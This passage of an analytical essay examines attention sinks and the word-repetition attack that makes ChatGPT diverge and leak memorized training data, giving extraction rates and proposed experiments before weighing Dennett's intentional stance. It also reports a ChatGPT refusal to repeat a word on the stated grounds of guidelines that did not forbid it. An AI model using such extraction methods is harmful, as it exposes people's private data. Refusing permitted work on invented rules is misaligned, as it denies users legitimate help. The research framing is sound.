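A model can leak only the training data it has memorized, and Nasr and colleagues conjecture that ChatGPT memorized an unusual amount. Companies that serve a model to millions of people save money by training a smaller model for longer. Good text is limited, so longer training means more passes over the same documents. Nasr and colleagues compared models trained on parts of one web dataset for different numbers of passes, and they could extract more training data from those trained for more passes. OpenAI has not said how many passes it used.

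But how much a model memorized can't be the whole explanation. When prompted with Wikipedia snippets, LLaMA 65B copied almost as much training data as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did, yet it almost never copied any after repeating a word.

Chat training has the better claim. In the 2025 version of their paper, Nasr and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 snippets. Llama 2 70B copied 4.11% of its tokens, and the chat version of the same model copied none. Fine-tuning chat models to continue text brought the copying back, and more of it when the examples were passages extracted from ChatGPT:

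| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on ordinary documents | Fine-tuned on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples is enough to undo much of what chat training does, because chat training leaves the memorized text in place. Nasr and colleagues explain that models need several passes over new data to forget old data, and that chat training is very short compared with pre-training. On this view, repetition is one of several ways to make a model stop behaving like a chat assistant, and the sink has no special connection with the leak. Fine-tuning extracts more training data than repetition does, and it involves no repeated tokens.

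In the same test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct copied 2.48% of its tokens, close to the roughly 3% that the chat model copied after repeating a word. The new-document account predicts this similarity, since a chat model that reverts to its pre-training behavior should copy about as much as a related model that wasn't trained to chat. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because the earlier and larger measurement put the instruct model's rate at 0.852%.

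Both sets of examples in the last two columns teach the model to continue text, but the extracted passages led GPT-3.5 to copy four times as much. How much a model recites evidently depends on the kind of text it has begun to write as well as on how much it has stored. This may partly explain why "company" yielded so much more than "know". Website terms and corporate boilerplate exist in thousands of near-identical copies, and a text that opens with "company" is already close to that kind of writing.

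None of this explains why LLaMA 65B, which has no chat fine-tuning to undo, copies less training data after a long repetition than under ordinary prompting.

### Repetition and the next sentence

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could repeat two-token words thousands of times, which is evidence against the explanation that models are just bad at copying over long runs and the sink is incidental. *When More Becomes Less*, a study from August 2026, also distinguishes the effect of repetition directly after a run from its effect one sentence later.

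Each prompt contained up to 30 copies of a noun in a row. In one version, the model predicted the next token directly after the last copy. In the other, it did so after the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". Directly after the last copy, the noun's probability rose with each copy and levelled off at about 20 copies in all three models tested this way. In the new sentence, the probability rose to an early peak and then fell in all 13 models. With Qwen2.5 14B, it fell from 22.3% after three copies to 6.5% after 30.

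More copies can thus weaken a word's influence on the next sentence while still strengthening its influence on the next token. If this continues in longer runs, a model that has stopped repeating "poem" would be less and less likely to return to it, and so more likely to write something else. The study doesn't explain why a model stops repeating in the first place, because at 30 copies the models were still very likely to repeat the word.

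The attention figures look at first like evidence of a sink. As the noun's probability fell, the run as a whole received more attention:

| Model | Attention on 3 copies | Attention on 30 copies | Predicted for 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 29% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% | 24% | 24% |

The last column comes from softmax arithmetic. If three copies take a share s of the attention and every score stays the same, 30 copies take 10s/(1 + 9s). The measured shares are at or below the calculated ones, so a sink isn't needed to explain the growth. The study leaves the mechanism open and lists sinks, the joint effect of many identical keys, and a preference for recent text as possible explanations.

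### Two missing experiments

No published study seems to have compared how much training data a model leaks with and without the patch that Yona and colleagues designed. They show sample outputs and say that leakage from their mixed-token attack was too difficult to assess.

Pythia would be convenient because its training data are public, but somebody would first have to find its sink neurons. The test would also have to be large. At a leak rate of 0.05%, 100,000 outputs contain about 50 leaks, and if the patch cut that to 25, the difference would be only just distinguishable from chance. Llama 2 70B Chat is a better subject. It copies no training data under ordinary prompts, though its base model has clearly memorized a great deal, so any copying after a repetition would be easy to attribute to the repetition, but it is not known whether repetition makes the model copy at all.

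Tests of patched models should measure leaks per divergent output as well as total leaks. A patched model that never stops repeating the token can't leak training data, but this would show only that the sink causes the divergence. If patched models still diverged sometimes, and leaked less when they did, the sink would also play a part in the leaking itself.

The attack with mixed tokens could separate the effect of the sinks from the effect of repeating one word. In Llama 2, the tokens "Sch" and "Com" both have very large norms after the second layer. A long run of different tokens from such a group might be full of sinks without resembling one repeated word. If it leaked as much training data as a run of "company" does, the sinks alone would be enough to explain the leak.

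The other experiment is to give repeated words to models that have no sinks, and the choice of model matters a great deal. The sigmoid models that Gu and colleagues trained lack sinks, but their attention weights don't sum to one, so 400 copies of a word produce a far larger output than one copy. These models therefore lack both the sink and the averaging that makes a long run resemble a single word. If such a model kept repeating the word, we couldn't tell which of the two differences was responsible. A gated model of the Qwen type keeps the averaging. Its gate depends only on the current token's hidden state, so the last of many copies should still approach the lone word, but the lone word is barely a sink. If gated models stop repeating a word as readily as ordinary models do, the averaging, not the sink, is responsible for the divergence.

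Researchers would have to check that the model has no sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still receive a substantial share of attention in DeepSeek-V4, even though that model has a learned parameter to absorb unneeded attention. It warns that the same may happen in gated models, and that other tokens with little meaning could become sinks instead.

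## What a belief-and-desire reading predicts for the two failures

People often explain a chatbot's behaviour as they would a person's. They might say that ChatGPT stopped writing "poem" because it got bored, or that Llama 2 stopped making sense because it forgot how the book began. The philosopher Daniel Dennett studied when such explanations work. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move.

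From the physical stance, one traces the electrical signals through the computer. From the design stance, one assumes that every part does its job and follows the program. From the intentional stance, one asks which move would be best, given the goal of winning and what the computer has registered about the position. An opponent has to use the intentional stance, because nobody can follow the program by hand during a game. A programmer improving the computer needs the design stance, and a technician repairing it needs the physical stance.

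Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional stance as a method for predicting behavior. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The method works for people nearly all the time, and to some extent for clams and thermostats.

A belief-and-desire explanation also has to predict well when circumstances change. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the example of a falling apple. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is about as simple as an explanation by gravity, but it gives worse predictions in other situations. Researchers have varied the circumstances of both failures, so belief-and-desire explanations of them can be checked in the same way.

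### Applying the recipe

For the first failure, the belief-and-desire reading treats Llama 2 as someone who wants to continue a book sensibly and remembers only what is in the cache. A person who had forgotten the first four words of a long novel would read on without noticing, so this reading predicts that eviction will do almost no harm. It also predicts no benefit from putting four line breaks where the words had been, since line breaks contain no information about the story.

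For the second failure, if we treat ChatGPT as an assistant that understands "repeat this word forever" and wants to help, it might comply until it reaches its length limit, stop after a reasonable number of repetitions, or object that the task is pointless. The stance often leaves several moves open in chess too, but it is still useful because it rules out most of the others. Here it rules out giving a stranger's contact details, which the user didn't ask for.

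The table compares these predictions with the results.

| Change | Belief-and-desire prediction | Result | Fact that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four tokens evicted | almost no harm | perplexity rises almost a thousandfold | attention weights sum to one, so other tokens get the sink's share |
| Line breaks in place of those tokens | no benefit | almost full recovery | the causal mask lets almost any opening token become a sink |
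| Cache recomputed from the same recent text | no change | fluent again | the oldest remaining token now attends only to itself |
| One-token word repeated | comply, stop or object | often unrelated text, after up to a few hundred copies | an average of identical values equals a single value |
| Two-token word repeated | comply, stop or object | thousands more copies, or an objection | the average mixes two different values |

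The explanation based on repetition is less certain than the one based on eviction, because the argument about identical values may not apply to ChatGPT, and repeating a two-token string can also cause divergence.

Someone who considers only what a word means has no reason to expect token boundaries to matter. Breitenbach and Wood point out that for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, "accomplishment" is one token with a leading space and three without. An assistant that understood the word would treat both versions alike.

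Meaning is also a poor guide to which different words act like repetitions. When Yona and colleagues gave Llama 2 the input "elements description", the second word's hidden state had a norm of 14.3 after the second layer's MLP, not far below the first word's 19.0. Normally only the first token has a norm that large. They group these two words with "September", "server" and "house" because the same attention head in the first layer handles them all.

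### Adjusting the beliefs to fit

Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our view of what the person knew or wanted. We might suppose, for example, that they didn't hear the question. We doubt that they are rational only later.

A belief-and-desire reading explains little about Llama 2's failure. The line-break result rules out missing information as the cause. Starting in the middle of a sentence can't have confused the model either, because the text starts in the same place when the cache is recomputed, and the model then does well. A reader with the same words and the same goal should do equally well with or without recomputation.

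Boredom looks more promising as an explanation for ChatGPT, since a bored assistant might well give up after 250 repetitions. But a two-token word takes twice as many steps to write, so a bored model should give up on it after fewer repetitions, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct repeated such words thousands of times. Nobody would have thought to say that the model finds one-token words duller before seeing this result. Dennett's example of this mistake is a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The description fits everything the lectern does, but we chose the desire already knowing that the lectern would stay put.

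### Whether these are malfunctions

A defender of the intentional stance can reply that it was never meant for such cases. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that anyone who wants to know how an alarm clock behaves when full of liquid helium must go back to physics. Damage can even make the usual descriptions inapplicable, such as the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. Dennett likewise thinks that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. On this view, there may also be no fact about what ChatGPT believed when it printed the email signature.

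The reply is fair, but unlike the amplifier, the model has no broken part in either failure. The chips work, and the software computes every dot product correctly. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, separate false beliefs caused by a breakdown of the system that forms beliefs from those that arise while it is working normally. Divergence resembles the second kind, because the model processes the 300th "poem" with the same formulas as every other token. *Intentional Systems* also allows for failures in which every part works, since intentional predictions assume an optimal design and can fail because of a weakness in it.

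The design stance should then succeed, and it does if the description is detailed enough. "The cache stores the earlier text" also describes the design, but it leads to the same wrong prediction as the comparison with a forgetful reader. Dennett notes that predicting an alarm clock's behavior more accurately may require describing its gears. The equivalent for a transformer is describing its queries, keys and values.

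Psychological words can be useful at that level as well. Yona and colleagues write of attention heads "preferring" other tokens and of repetition confusing the first layer. Dennett compares such language to a loan of intelligence, because a theory that uses it must eventually replace it with a mechanism that needs no understanding. For Llama 2, Yona and colleagues' account of queries, keys and averaged values can replace both words, but nobody has provided a mechanism to replace "boredom".

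### What the reading gets right

Comparing the cache to a person's memory works for the information in a text, but not for the sink. It correctly predicts that Llama 2 can't answer questions about evicted lines, even with the sink kept in the cache, just as a person couldn't answer questions about lines they had forgotten.

The stance also predicts that the model will object to pointless tasks. Asked to repeat a word of several tokens, ChatGPT sometimes replied that this "would not be productive", as a sensible assistant might. It gave similar reasons in December 2023, when it refused to write "chill" 100 times for Business Today's *ChatGPT will take serious offense* (2023). OpenAI had begun to restrict such requests by then, so the December refusal is weaker evidence of how the model itself would respond to a pointless task.

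That headline describes the refusal as "offense", which is a feeling, but nothing the article reports supports that reading. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that phrases such as "my phone thinks we're in the car park" are harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask a watch to do better next time. People do question chatbots, however. When Business Today asked ChatGPT why it had refused, the model replied that repetition served no useful purpose and broke the platform's guidelines, though OpenAI's rules did not specifically forbid repetition. That is the kind of reason an assistant would give, but it may not be what caused the refusal.

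The best argument for the stance is that it helps predict what a model writes after divergence. Softmax and the causal mask may explain why a model stops repeating a word, but we can't use them to predict whether it will then write a poem or an email signature. BGR's *This Bizarre Trick Broke ChatGPT's Computer Brain* describes how ChatGPT was supposed to repeat a single letter and drifted into an advertisement for French bulldog puppies. Once the advertisement has begun, anyone can guess roughly what comes next by asking what a dog breeder wants from a reader. As expected, the text mentions vet checks, offers a one-year health guarantee and invites people to call or email.

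Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone, yet miss that many different movements would have placed the same order. Someone who knew only the model's arithmetic would miss a similar pattern in the advertisement. But the beliefs and desires that help here are those of an imagined breeder, not of the assistant that received the request, and nothing about the assistant would have led us to expect a breeder.

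*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a more general form of this problem. It counts a belief as real to the extent that attributing it helps predict behaviour, but warns that attributing beliefs in this way can be much harder with language models than with people or animals. This is because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Repeating one word a few hundred times may be an unintended change of context.

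### Signs of distress

Some text that follows a long repetition sounds unhappy. BGR reports that the website Futurism tried the same trick with other letters. After a run of "D", ChatGPT produced guitar chords and then the words "You threw me out to rot / Oh, why would you leave me".

This line is probably from a song about a break-up, since D is the name of a chord and the line comes with chord symbols. It would be alarming as a message from ChatGPT, but a reader who takes it as a confession would need a reason not to read the puppy advertisement as ChatGPT describing itself too. BGR presents both outputs as glitches.

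Other reports of apparent distress involve repetition that nobody requested. Cook (2025), in *Self-loathing AI*, quotes a Business Insider report in which Google's Gemini called itself a disgrace to this planet, then to this universe, and so on up to "all possible and impossible universes". Repetition can be a sign of strong feeling in a person, but in a language model each copy of a phrase can make the next one more likely, so the length of the loop is weak evidence of how strong any feeling is. This effect doesn't explain why the first sentence was self-critical. The training text might, since it presumably includes plenty of complaints from frustrated programmers, and in another outburst that Cook quotes, Gemini had failed to solve a programming problem.

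During an outage in February 2024, which OpenAI fixed by the next day, ChatGPT gave many users nonsense and sometimes repeated one phrase over and over. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Went Completely Off the Rails for Hours* quotes users who said it had gone insane or "lost its mind". These users were describing how the output looked to them, which is not evidence of a mental state.

A behaviour called answer thrashing is harder to dismiss. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Driven* quotes that model's summary of a case in which the model computes the correct answer to a problem, a memorized wrong answer overrides that answer, and the model writes "I think a demon has possessed me". Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists answer thrashing among observations that may be relevant to the model's welfare. If the summary is accurate, the sentence about the demon at least corresponds to a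 real conflict in the computation. That doesn't show that the model feels anything. When asked for comment, Claude Opus 4.6 said it didn't know whether the sentence was a sophisticated language pattern or a genuine welfare concern.

Nobody has shown a similar correspondence for the text that follows a run of "D". To argue that repetition reveals a hidden self, researchers would have to find complaints after many unrelated words, not only after those that suggest song lyrics. They would also have to compare how often the complaints appear with how often a base model produces them when writing freely, because a model that falls back on its pre-training text will produce some sad sentences anyway.

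Neither failure settles whether language models have beliefs, since people have lapses too and we still say they believe things. Asking what a helpful assistant would do is a good way to predict how ChatGPT will respond to an ordinary request. But predicting whether a full cache or a long run of "poem" will make a model incoherent requires knowing which tokens the model can attend to and how it divides its attention among them.
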